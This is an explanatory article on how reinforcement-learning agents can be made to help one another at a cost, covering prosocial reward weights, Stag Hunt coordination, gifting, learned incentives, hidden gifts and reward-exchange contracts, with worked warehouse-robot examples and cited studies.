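# Cooperative AI agents and the cost of helping

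## What it means for an artificial agent to help at a cost

An artificial agent is a program that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions in an environment such as a video game or a warehouse. Many agents learn what to do by reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries actions without being told which are right and receives a number, called the reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. When several agents share an environment, one agent's actions can raise or lower another's reward. An agent that learns only from its own reward will normally help another only when helping also raises that reward. An agent helps at a cost when it gives up some of its own expected reward so that another gains, and this requires something extra in the design.

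### Two robots and two gates

Suppose two robots, A and B, work in neighbouring aisles of a warehouse. Each scores one point for every parcel it delivers and can deliver one parcel per round without help. A gate closes off the back of each aisle, and its switch is in the other aisle. If A stops to press the switch for B's gate, A has no time to deliver its own parcel, but B can reach three more parcels. The same is true in reverse if B presses the switch for A's gate.

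A robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. Training tries to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a parcel delivered next round counts as 0.9 of a parcel now, and one delivered the round after that counts as 0.81. In Q-learning, a common learning method, the agent estimates the return from each action in each situation and adjusts the estimate slightly after every try. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it experiments at random.

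The standard description of a setting with two learners is a Markov game. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states (where the robots, parcels and gates are), a list of actions for each agent, a transition rule, and a separate reward function for each agent. The transition rule gives the probability of the next state from the present state and all the agents' actions. Often an agent sees only part of the state, as when A cannot see into B's aisle. Du and colleagues also point out a difficulty that a lone learner does not face. Each agent has to learn in an environment that keeps changing, because the other agents are changing their policies too.

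Pressing the switch is only part of cooperating. A robot must first drive to the switch, perhaps wait there, and decide how often the trip is worth making. For this reason, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperativeness is a property of whole policies and comes in degrees. Below, "A presses" means that A follows a policy that reliably presses the switch.

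Suppose each robot now learns only from the parcels it delivers itself. If B never presses the switch, A delivers one parcel by ignoring it and none by pressing it. If B does press, A delivers four by ignoring it and three by pressing it. Ignoring the switch gains A one parcel in both cases, and the same is true for B, so training teaches both robots to stop pressing. Each then delivers one parcel a round, when it could have delivered three if both had kept pressing.

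### What counts as a cost

An agent's environment reward is the score it earns from its own task. Costly helping is an action that lowers the helper's expected environment reward by c and raises the recipient's by b. In the warehouse, c is 1 and b is 3.

Whether an agent loses by helping depends on the period over which the effects are counted. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) classifies social behaviour by its lifetime effects on the actor and the recipient. A behaviour that leaves the actor worse off and benefits the recipient is altruism, and one that benefits both is mutual benefit, even if the actor loses something at first. For a learning agent, the natural counterpart of a lifetime is the return. Suppose that B, once through its gate, clears an obstruction and so lets A deliver two extra parcels in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the switch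 changes A's return by −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. A robot trained only on its own parcels could therefore learn to press the switch as an investment, although the act would look generous to someone who watched a single round.

Some help requires no sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of someone too ill to use a theatre ticket who calls the box office so that another person can have it. The caller's motive may be purely altruistic, but they give up nothing. Likewise, a robot that has finished its deliveries gives up nothing by operating the switch as it passes on its way to the charger.

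A third case is easy to confuse with costly helping because the behaviour can look identical, but the helper has no task of its own to give up. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a small grid world with a door that stays open only while a helper stands on a switch. Another agent, the leader, can then walk through and collect an apple. The helper has no apples of its own to collect, and the paper defines its performance as the leader's reward. This is a good test of whether an agent can work out what would be useful to another, but not of whether it would still help if that meant neglecting its own task.

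Different literatures use the word "altruism" for all of this, which causes confusion. Du and colleagues note that in multi-agent learning it means caring about others' wellbeing, "but not necessarily at their own expense". Philosophers usually use it to mean a motive. Measuring costs and benefits in environment reward leaves motive out, which seems right for agents whose motives are hard to establish. But this measure also counts accidents, such as when a half-trained robot hits the switch by mistake, lowering its own score and raising B's. An experiment on costly helping therefore needs a comparison with agents trained only on their own reward.

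### A weight on the other's reward

The simplest way to get costly helping out of a reward learner is to change what it learns from. Give the agent a total reward:

total reward = own environment reward + λ × the other's environment reward

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) describes the weight an agent gives to another's welfare as a scale, λ (lambda). When λ is 0, the agent ignores the other's welfare. At 1 it values the other's welfare as much as its own, and at −1 it values harm to the other as much as gain to itself.

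If the agent doesn't help, its total reward is own + λ × other. Helping lowers its own reward by c and raises the other's by b, so the total becomes (own − c) + λ × (other + b). The difference is λb − c, so the agent does better by helping when λ exceeds c/b. In the warehouse, this threshold is 1/3. If λ is 0.5, pressing the switch changes A's total reward by −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so training will favour it. If λ is 0.2, the change is −0.4 and A does not press the switch.

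*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) derives the same inequality, which biologists call Hamilton's rule when λ is genetic relatedness. The researchers also tested it on simple Q-learners that played one another, fixing c at 1, varying b and giving different pairs different weights. Cooperation appeared at the predicted threshold, and without the added term every agent stopped cooperating. Because the learners optimized only the immediate payoff, the experiment is a clean test of the one-step rule but gives little evidence about long tasks, where b and c have to include all the later effects of the help.

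The inequality describes which behaviour training will reinforce, and agents don't have to calculate it themselves. Both b and c are expected values, so if the gate jams half the time, b falls to 1.5 and the threshold doubles to 2/3.

Papers define the weight differently, so their values may not be directly comparable. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use (1 − α) × own + α × partner's, so raising the partner's share lowers the agent's own. In this form, the warehouse threshold of λ = 1/3 becomes α = 1/4. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put α on the agent's own reward, so their fully selfish agent has α = 1, where Peysakhovich and Lerer's has α = 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis apply λ to the average reward of the other agents,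 so group size also matters. In a group of four, a benefit to one recipient counts for only a third as much, and A would need a λ above 1 to press a switch that helped B alone.

Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly stop at equal weights, λ = 1 in the notation above, for a good reason. Up to that point, an agent gives up reward only when the recipient gains more than the agent loses, so the combined reward rises. Beyond it, the combined reward can fall. At λ = 2, for example, an agent would give up 1.5 points so that another could gain 1. Even equal weights can require large sacrifices. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, observe that a rule that simply adds up everyone's welfare might have a healthy person donate a kidney to a stranger, since the stranger's gain outweighs the donor's loss. Most people would still object to a system that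 imposed the operation.

### Is it a sacrifice if the agent maximises its reward?

With λ at 0.5, robot A presses the switch because pressing gives it more total reward, so it is unclear in what sense it has given anything up.

A similar puzzle arises for people. If everyone always does what they most desire, and doing so counts as selfish, then every act is selfish, even that of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the trivial version of psychological egoism. It replies that a soldier who pushes someone else onto the grenade is also doing what he most desires, yet we still think the two soldiers differ significantly. A definition of selfishness that leaves out this difference is not useful.

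The question is easier to answer for artificial agents, because their total reward and environment reward are both written down. "Sacrifice" has to mean a loss of environment reward, such as A's drop from one parcel to none, because a well-trained agent never gives up total reward except by mistake.

This matters in practice because people often train an agent on one reward and score it on another. Changing the scoring rule does not change the agent's policy unless training continues. Suppose a designer trains A with λ at 0.5, and a buyer then compares warehouse robots by parcels delivered. A scores worse than a robot that never presses back. If the buyer keeps only the top scorers, the helpful policy disappears from the fleet, even though nobody decided to remove it. The same mismatch arises when designers train agents on a group reward, which gives every member the group's combined result,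 and then test them on individual scores.

An agent may score low because it was helping or because it was bad at its job. Telling the two apart requires checking the recipient's score too, and even that may not be enough. Villin and Dimitrakakis warn that the same behaviour could come from a desire to help, to harm or to manipulate. Training on a total reward also doesn't always lower an agent's own score. Peysakhovich and Lerer found games in which an agent that valued its partner's reward ended up with more for itself.

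### Dilemmas and coordination problems

An agent that values the other agent's reward may earn less reward itself, depending on the game. The payoff table below shows the warehouse, with A's parcels first in each cell and B's second.

| | B presses | B ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **A presses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A ignores** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Leibo and colleagues give these numbers for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. Each agent gains by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. The cell with 4 in it represents free-riding, which means benefiting from another agent's sacrifice without contributing. With more agents, the temptation is to benefit from a shared resource while leaving others to make the sacrifice needed to provide it. Wei and colleagues call these situations public goods dilemmas.

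In a variant of the job, a heavy crate is worth four points to each robot, but only if both lift it. A robot that goes to the crate alone gets nothing. A robot that stays with the ordinary parcels gets three points if the other goes to the crate, and one point if both stay and compete for the same parcels.

| | B lifts | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **A lifts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A stays** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

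This is the Stag Hunt, a coordination problem. If B lifts, A's best selfish choice is to lift too, since four beats three. Neither robot could gain by backing out alone, so joint lifting is a Nash equilibrium. But both staying is also an equilibrium, and a robot that doubts that its partner will lift has reason to stay.

Definitions of "social dilemma" vary. Leibo and colleagues include both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, because their definition requires either greed (an agent gets more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it) or fear (an agent gets less when it is exploited than when both refuse to cooperate). *Fairness over Equality* (2026) likewise identifies both greed and fear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only fear in the Stag Hunt. For the study of costly helping, it is better to reserve the term for games with greed, because those are the only games where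 an agent gets less by cooperating with a cooperator than by exploiting it.

The two cases differ in how much weight, λ, each robot must put on the other's payoff for cooperation to be stable. Both robots pressing is stable when neither would gain by stopping, which requires 3 + 3λ ≥ 4 + 0λ, so λ must again be at least 1/3. For the crate, the condition is 4 + 4λ ≥ 3 + 0λ, which holds even at λ = 0. Xu and colleagues reach the same contrast using the logarithms of payoffs, with a positive threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a threshold of zero in the Stag Hunt. A positive weight may still make two robots more likely to end up at the crate together, but neither has to accept a loss once they are there.

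### Who sets the weight, and who pays

The formula leaves several questions open, including how to set the weight λ, and the same questions arise for agents built on rival approaches. A designer may fix λ in advance, or it may be set by a measure of similarity between agents, as in Rosseau and colleagues' experiment. This choice determines who receives help.

The helper must also know the other agent's reward, because the formula needs it as an input. Wei and colleagues, like Villin and Dimitrakakis, assume that agents have access to it. A simulation can supply this reward directly, but a robot sharing a warehouse with another company's machine, or with a person, would have to estimate it. A confident but wrong estimate of b leads to unwanted help.

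The robot that helps may not be the only one to bear the cost. In the table above, both robots press and both end up better off. If only A's aisle had a switch, A would deliver nothing every round while B delivered four parcels, and with λ above 1/3, training would still reward A for pressing. The customers waiting for A's parcels would also lose out, and they may never have agreed to that. Who benefits depends on what B's reward represents, because λ multiplies that reward whether B is delivering medicine or doing something its neighbours object to.

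## The Stag Hunt: valuing a partner's reward, or giving reward away

The crate job is one version of the Stag Hunt, which is named after a story about two hunters. They can catch a stag only together, but each can gather mushrooms alone. Suppose each hunter gets a reward of 4 if they hunt together. A hunter who hunts alone gets 0, and one who gathers mushrooms gets 3 whatever the other does.

| | B hunts | B forages |
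|---|---|---|
| **A hunts** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A forages** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

As with the crate, an agent that doubts its partner has reason to play safe, and the payoffs determine how much doubt is enough. If a selfish A expects B to hunt with probability p, hunting is worth 4p to A and foraging is worth 3, so A hunts only if p is above 75%. B faces the same calculation, and its doubts about A give A more reason to doubt B.

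### Hunting on worse odds

If A counts B's reward as much as its own (λ = 1), hunting is worth 8 to A when B also hunts. When B forages, hunting is worth 3, because A gets nothing but B gets its mushrooms. Foraging is worth 3 if B hunts, because B gets nothing, and 6 if both forage. Hunting is the better choice when 8p + 3(1 − p) > 3p + 6(1 − p), which means p must be above 37.5%. For other values of λ, the threshold is 3 / (4(1 + λ)).

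The whole difference comes from the case where B hunts and A stays away. B then loses 4, which a selfish A ignores. A still gets nothing if it hunts alone, so its own risk is the same, but valuing B's reward makes A take that risk even when B is less likely to hunt.

Peysakhovich and Lerer used this to predict what learning agents will do. In their model, each agent starts with a belief about its partner, takes the best action given that belief, and updates the belief after seeing what the partner does. If both beliefs start above their thresholds, both agents hunt, which raises both beliefs, so they keep hunting. If both start below, the agents keep foraging. If only one starts above, the outcome depends on how the agents learn. The starting points that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction. They prove that the basin for joint hunting grows as either agent puts more weight on the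 other's reward.

If starting beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two selfish agents in the game above would both start above their thresholds in about 6% of cases. This rises to about 16% if one agent values its partner's reward as much as its own, and to 39% if both do.

In some Stag Hunts, two agents can learn to cooperate even if only one of them gives enough weight to its partner's reward. In the crate job, where two robots that both stay get only 1 each, a robot with λ above 1/2 does better by lifting no matter what its partner does, and a selfish partner can then learn to join it. So a designer who controls only one agent and cares only about that agent's score may still want it to value its partner's reward.

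### The 2017 experiments and the two costs

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea on agents that learned by policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly to make actions followed by higher returns more likely. In the two-action game, giving one agent equal weights worked almost as well as giving them to both, although some pairs still settled on foraging.

Coordination was harder in groups of five. On a star-shaped network, the outer agents played only with the one in the middle. Making that middle agent prosocial (meaning that it values its partner's reward) made the whole group much more likely to hunt. When every agent played with every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a third game, the member who put in the least effort determined the result for everyone, and the group coordinated badly even when all five were prosocial.

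The researchers then built Markov games on a 5 × 5 grid, in which agents had to learn how to carry out a hunt as well as whether to join one. In Markov Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 point and a stag is worth 5 to each agent if they reach it together, but an agent that meets the stag alone loses points. In Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait for it to ripen, when picking it gives each agent 2 points. In Escalation, each agent earns a point for every step they take together along a path, but if one breaks off, the other receives a penalty that grows with the length of the streak. A version of the Atari game Pong followed the same pattern.

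Prosocial pairs generally coordinated better than selfish ones, though the effect was weak in Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest version of Harvest. A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but hardly at all in Markov Stag Hunt, a difference Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute to exploration. In Harvest, an agent that waits for plants to ripen makes it easy for the other to discover that waiting brings more reward. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases whichever agent is nearer, so during early random play that agent tends to meet the stag alone and learns to avoid it. The belief model does not capture this problem because its agents already know the reward for hunting together.

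Peysakhovich and Lerer name two drawbacks of prosociality. One is that a prosocial agent can be exploited if any part of the game is a social dilemma. In the warehouse with two gates, a robot A with λ = 1 keeps pressing the switch even for a selfish B that never presses back, because 0 + 4 is more than 1 + 1. A then delivers nothing, which is less than it would deliver if both were selfish. For such games, they suggest policies that cooperate only as long as the partner does.

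Adding a partner's reward to the agent's own also makes learning noisier. Much of the variation in the partner's reward has nothing to do with what the agent has just done, so the agent needs more experience to pick out the effects of its own actions.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI had to deal with the same noise when it trained OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight each other in this game. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes, OpenAI blended each hero's reward with the team's using a setting it called team spirit, written τ (tau):

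hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

At τ = 0 each hero learns only from its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five share rewards equally. The team average includes the hero's own reward, so λ is lower than τ between these two values. At τ = 0.3, a hero's own points count for 0.76 and each teammate's for 0.06, so λ is only about 0.08. A teammate would have to gain almost 13 points to justify a hero giving up one. At τ = 0.8, λ is about 0.44, and at τ = 1 it is 1.

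OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during the main training run. It started low to give each hero a clearer signal while it was still learning to fight, and aimed for 1 because only the team can win. A later run with a simpler schedule raised τ to 0.8 and matched the original system's skill before the planned rise to 1. OpenAI also changed other settings during that run, so we can't tell from it how much team spirit contributed.

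One developer trained all five of OpenAI Five's heroes for a shared goal, so they did not face the risk that a stranger would exploit their prosocial behavior. At τ = 1, their training signal is a group reward, which is discussed below for language-model agents.

### Gifts that cost the giver and gifts that do not

To put a weight on a partner's reward, a designer must change what the agent is trained to maximise. Gifting instead adds an action that the agent can learn to use to pass reward to others. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced the idea and compared three versions. With zero-sum gifts, giving away 1 point reduces the agent's own reward by 1 point. With a fixed budget, each agent starts every episode with 40 points that it can only give away, so giving does not reduce its own reward. A replenishable budget starts empty and gains 1 point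 for every 2 apples the agent collects.

The recipient of a zero-sum gift gains no more reward than the giver loses. By the rule λ > c/b, an agent would need to put a weight above 1 on the recipient's reward to give purely for the recipient's sake. A selfish agent can gain only if the gift changes what others do later. Budget gifts avoid this obstacle, but they add reward that nobody earned from the task. Lupu and Precup warn that large budgets could distract agents from the task.

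In their experiment, an agent had to give up a move to make even a budget gift. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) still uses both zero-sum and budget gifts, but it makes the gift a separate yes-or-no decision alongside the ordinary move, so the agent no longer gives up a move.

Lupu and Precup tested gifting in a different game also called Harvest. Ten agents collect apples, which regrow more slowly when few are left nearby and never regrow in an area stripped bare. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another from the game for 25 steps. Without gifts, the agents went through a long greedy phase in which they stripped the orchard and everyone's score collapsed. They recovered by learning to remove one another, which left fewer agents collecting apples. The same collapse happened with both kinds of budget gift. Agents with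 zero-sum gifts avoided it and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 training episodes sooner.

Generosity does not explain most of this result. Agents take some actions at random during training, so they sometimes gave by accident, which lost them a point whenever another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think that the agents learned to avoid this loss by removing whoever stood in front of them. The agents were already good at shooting each other by the time apples became scarce.

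Agents trained with zero-sum gifts also showed some sign of restraint, as they still took longer to become greedy when the researchers disabled both the removal beam and gifting. But gifting had almost stopped by the end of training in every version, since each agent did better by accepting gifts and making none. The agents could not tell one another apart, so they could not favour those that gave back. Lupu and Precup think lasting generosity requires some way of identifying cheats.

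### Which starting points lead to the stag

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied zero-sum gifts in the Stag Hunt. They proved that in a single round an agent always earns more by making the same move without a gift, whatever the other agent does. No equilibrium includes gifts, so the game's original equilibria are unchanged. Gifts can only influence which equilibrium the agents learn to reach.

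To study that influence, the researchers gave each agent four actions: hunt or forage, with or without a gift of 10 points. They calculated where learning would lead from many starting policies, assuming that each agent always changed its policy in the direction that most increased its own expected reward. More of the starting policies led to joint hunting when gifts were available.

They also trained agents by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network makes the estimates, with 1,024 random starts for each version of the game. The payoff was 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, while the payoff for hunting alone varied. The second column of the table follows from these payoffs.

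| Payoff for hunting alone | How sure of its partner a selfish agent must be | Runs ending in joint hunting, no gifts | Runs ending in joint hunting, with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifting helped when hunting alone carried a large penalty and did slight harm when the penalty was smaller. Even with gifts, about four runs in five failed to reach joint hunting. The benefit shrank in larger groups. With four agents all playing one another, gifts raised the success rate only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

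Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to early gifts reducing the risk of hunting. This seems inconsistent with a single-round game, where both agents choose at the same moment. A receives the same gift whether or not it hunts, so the gift cannot affect its choice. A's own gifts do affect its learning, because it loses points by giving. In the calculated version, this penalty pushes A away from giving and towards plain hunting or plain foraging, whichever it already chooses more often. An agent that starts out leaning towards hunting may therefore settle on it before the losses from hunting alone discourage it. If so, what agents lost by giving mattered more than what they gained by receiving, much as in the orchard.

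Agents can also exchange fixed shares of their rewards, which *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses as a measuring tool.

### Learning what to pay for

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to giving reward away. The giver loses reward immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes. A learner that judges an action by what follows in the same episode therefore counts the loss but misses the benefit.

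Their alternative, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a second neural network called an incentive function. It takes in what the giver observes and what the other agents do, and sets how much reward to pay each of them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each recipient's total reward is its environment reward plus the incentives it receives.
2. Each recipient updates its policy using that total.
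3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environment reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid out in the first.

For the fourth step, the giver needs to know how a slightly different payment would have changed its later reward. The chain rule from calculus splits this into two parts:

effect of payment on giver's reward = effect of payment on recipient's new policy × effect of that policy on giver's reward

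The formula for the recipient's policy update includes the reward it receives from the giver, so the giver can differentiate through that update. With several recipients, the giver adds up the products. The basic method assumes the giver knows the others' policies and how they learn. In a decentralised version, the giver estimates their policies from their behaviour. This version learned more slowly but still worked in the Escape Room game described below.

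Yang and colleagues analyze a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. Each agent can also give the other a reward that depends on whether it cooperates or defects. The recipient becomes more likely to cooperate whenever the reward for cooperating exceeds the reward for defecting by more than 1 point. Because the giver gains 2 points when its partner cooperates, its updates keep raising the reward for cooperating and lowering the reward for defecting. They prove that two such agents end up cooperating. However, the proof leaves out the points an agent loses by giving rewards, and the matching experiment set that loss to zero.

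Helping did reduce the helper's own reward in their Escape Room game, where one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Ordinary learners either stayed where they were or both headed for the door. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the best possible combined reward of 9. Agents with a simple give-reward action sometimes succeeded too, but their results varied widely between runs.

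Payment can also lead much simpler learners to help each other. In *History Matters* (2026), two Q-learning agents took turns having the chance to help. They learned to refuse, but they learned to help when they could transfer money to each other.

### When the payments stop

An agent that learns to give away less reward has a reason to stop giving once the recipient has formed a habit. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this in a version of Escape Room in which only one agent could pull the lever and only the other could leave. The lever-puller's average reward was below zero, although it could have had zero by doing nothing. By the time the rewards it received from the other agent no longer made up for what it lost by pulling the lever, it was experimenting too little to discover that it should stop. Yang and colleagues left the misuse of incentives as an open problem.

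Chelărescu's master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), defines an agent's exploitation as the amount by which its reward, including payments, falls short of what it would have earned as an independent learner. The measure is zero if the agent does at least as well with the payments. Chelărescu lowered the reward for leaving the Escape Room to 1.1, so that independent learners stayed put and scored zero. With LIO, one agent collected the exit reward while the other kept pulling the lever at a loss after the payments had stopped.

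The proposed remedy was an extra action that let recipients reject payments. It prevented the exploitation but also ended the cooperation, and both agents went back to staying put. The test was demanding because a payment below 1 would leave the lever-puller worse off, and one above 1.1 would leave the giver worse off. Chelărescu suggested that recipients should instead learn when to reject payments the way LIO agents learn when to make them, by looking ahead to the effects on learning.

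Giving reward away can also leave the giver worse off. In Cleanup, a game in which someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, Chelărescu found that the cleaner who received reward scored about +100, while the apple collector who gave it scored about −60. Independent learners scored about +5 each. The giver probably did so badly because of a setting that Yang and colleagues chose for this game and Chelărescu kept. During training, each point given away counted as only one ten-thousandth of a point against the giver, so the giver was barely penalized for gifts that could greatly lower its final score.

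Agents can also give reward to deliberately manipulate others. *PIMbot* (2023) describes how a hostile robot can send false incentives large enough to outweigh the rewards that other robots get from their own tasks. An agent that accepts reward from strangers lets them change what it learns to do, so it needs a way to check or limit what it accepts.

### Help that the recipient cannot see

A gift of reward shows up in the recipient's training, but a lot of useful help does not. For example, a driver may take a parking space without ever knowing that a neighbour left it free. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call such acts hidden gifts and study them in a game called the Manitokan task. The game is named after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains, who left goods at effigies for others to use.

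Two agents share a small grid. Each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets 0.5 points for opening its door, and when both doors are open, each agent gets 1 more point. To earn that extra point, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. Each agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other has already used it.

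An agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key, so it gives up nothing by dropping it. Learning to drop it is hard because of credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a reward. The shared reward comes some time after the drop, and only if the other agent has learned to find the key and take it to its own door. Early in training it usually hasn't, so dropping the key seems to achieve nothing. The other agent also gets no sign that anyone helped it, so it has nothing to reciprocate.

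Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms, several of them designed to assign credit within a team. All nine ended up earning the shared reward less often than agents that acted at random. Four of them (VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN), which combine the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team, stopped dropping the key altogether. Others, such as MAPPO, learned to open their own doors but rarely passed on the key.

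The researchers then gave some of the agents more information. Telling them whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no real difference. Telling them their own last action helped only the simplest policy-gradient learners. These agents also had a memory, so they could now connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed.

Even the agents that succeeded were erratic. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the shared reward's dependence on the other agent's policy, which keeps changing. To account for this, they derive a correction to the policy gradient that scales the shared reward's gradient by a measure of how uncertain the other agent's policy is at the end of the episode. A variant called self-correction computes this measure from the agent's own policy, on the grounds that the best policy is the same for both agents.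 Self-correction therefore needs no access to the other agent, but the designer must be able to separate the shared reward from the individual one.

In longer training runs, the policy-gradient agents reached fairly high success rates with or without a correction. Those with self-correction gave the steadiest results, and were also steadier than agents using LOLA, an earlier method in which each agent needs access to the other's policy to anticipate its next learning step.

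A bonus for dropping the key after using it helped agents succeed sooner, but a penalty for keeping it taught them to avoid the key. When Malenfant and Richards removed the individual reward and left only the shared one, agents succeeded much less often.

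## How much self-interest a group can tolerate

Agents in the Manitokan task did worse when they had only a shared reward to learn from, but warehouse robots that keep all of their own reward stop pressing the switches. Between these extremes, there should be a largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still helping the others. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate that share.

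### A contract to share rewards

Suppose that before the game starts, every agent agrees to keep a share s of its environment reward and to split the rest equally among the others. With n agents, each one ends up with:

total reward = s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

Willis and colleagues call this reward exchange. An agent decides only once whether to give, whereas with gifting it decides repeatedly. The exchange creates no new reward, since whatever one agent hands over, another receives.

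Take the two robots again. When A presses the switch it loses c, but it would have kept only a share s of that, so pressing really costs it sc. B gains b and passes (1 − s)b back to A. Pressing therefore pays when (1 − s)b is at least sc, which means that s can be at most b/(b + c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 0.75. These are the warehouse payoffs after each robot has passed on a quarter of its parcels:

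| | B presses | B ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **A presses** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **A ignores** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B presses, A gets 3 whether or not A presses, and if B doesn't, A gets 1 either way. If the robots kept any less than 0.75, A would do better by pressing, whatever B did.

This limit is the self-interest level, written s*. Formally, it is the largest s such that, for every agent and every combination of choices by the others, the agent's total reward from cooperating is at least its total reward from defecting. (Exactly at s*, as in the table, an agent may be indifferent.)

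Dividing an agent's total reward by s does not change which action is best for it. With two agents, the result is the agent's own reward plus (1 − s)/s times the other's reward, so reward exchange gives the same incentives as a weight of λ = (1 − s)/s. At s = 0.75, λ is 1/3, the threshold found earlier, and at s = 0.5, λ is 1.

The two schemes differ in who ends up with the parcels. A designer who sets λ changes what A learns to value, but B still keeps everything it delivers. Under reward exchange, B gives some of its parcels to A, so an A that presses for a partner that never presses back gets 1 instead of nothing. Willis and colleagues see this as the advantage of a contract, because an independent owner has little reason to make its agent care about strangers but may well sign a deal that leaves everyone better off. The deal needs a currency that all the agents value equally, and a way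 to enforce it. For enforcement, Willis and colleagues suggest legal contracts, code that makes the transfers automatically, or having agents submit programs that can inspect one another before playing.

Some agents will still refuse to sign a contract. In the game of Chicken, an agent gets a reward of 4 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 if both cooperate. If it is already confident that the other agent will cooperate, signing would only reduce its reward.

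The definition is also stricter than it may look, because Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be the best choice whatever the partner does. In the crate job, lifting together is stable even for selfish robots, but the self-interest level is 2/3 rather than 1 because lifting must also be A's best choice when B stays with the ordinary parcels. If A stays too, it gets 1 point. If A lifts alone, it earns nothing itself but receives a share 1 − s of B's 3 points, and 3(1 − s) is at least 1 only if s is at most 2/3.

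### More agents, smaller shares

Now suppose there are n robots and that pressing a switch still costs the helper c and produces b in total for the others. The helper gets back only (1 − s)/(n − 1) of that benefit, so the limit becomes:

s* = b / (b + (n − 1)c)

For b = 3 and c = 1, the group can tolerate self-interest of up to s = 0.6 with three robots and s = 1/3 with seven. This limit never falls below 1/n in a social dilemma, because at s = 1/n every agent receives an equal share of the group's total, and cooperating always raises that total.

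s* falls as the group grows because each robot has to put weight on more others, not because large groups are more tempted to defect. Relative to its weight on itself, the weight a robot has to put on any one of the others is (1 − s)/((n − 1)s), which stays at 1/3. With six others instead of one, the robot has to place that same weight six times, so it keeps less for itself. If pressing gave 3 parcels to each of the others, s* would stay at 0.75 in a group of any size.

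Splitting the reward equally can also make agents give away more than necessary. For example, three robots might form a ring in which A's switch opens B's gate, B's opens C's, and C's opens A's. Under an equal split, each can keep only 0.6 of its reward. But A's deliveries depend on C and not on B, so A can give a quarter of its reward to C and nothing to B. If each robot gives a quarter to the one that opens its gate, each keeps 0.75. Willis and colleagues use the term "general self-interest level" for the highest share that agents can keep under any such arrangement. When each robot's help benefits both of the others equally, choosing recipients doesn't raise this level above 0.6.

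They find this level with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. The program finds the division of rewards that maximises the smallest share any agent retains, while ensuring that no agent gains by defecting. For n agents, this requires n × 2^(n−1) no-defection constraints, which is 448 for seven agents and over ten million for twenty.

### Estimating the level by training

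A Markov game has too many policies for this kind of calculation, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates s* by training agents and observing when they start to cooperate.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as full cooperation. The researchers use the combined reward of agents trained on a group reward (s = 1/n) as the benchmark. They estimate s* as the largest s at which agents earn about the same combined reward.

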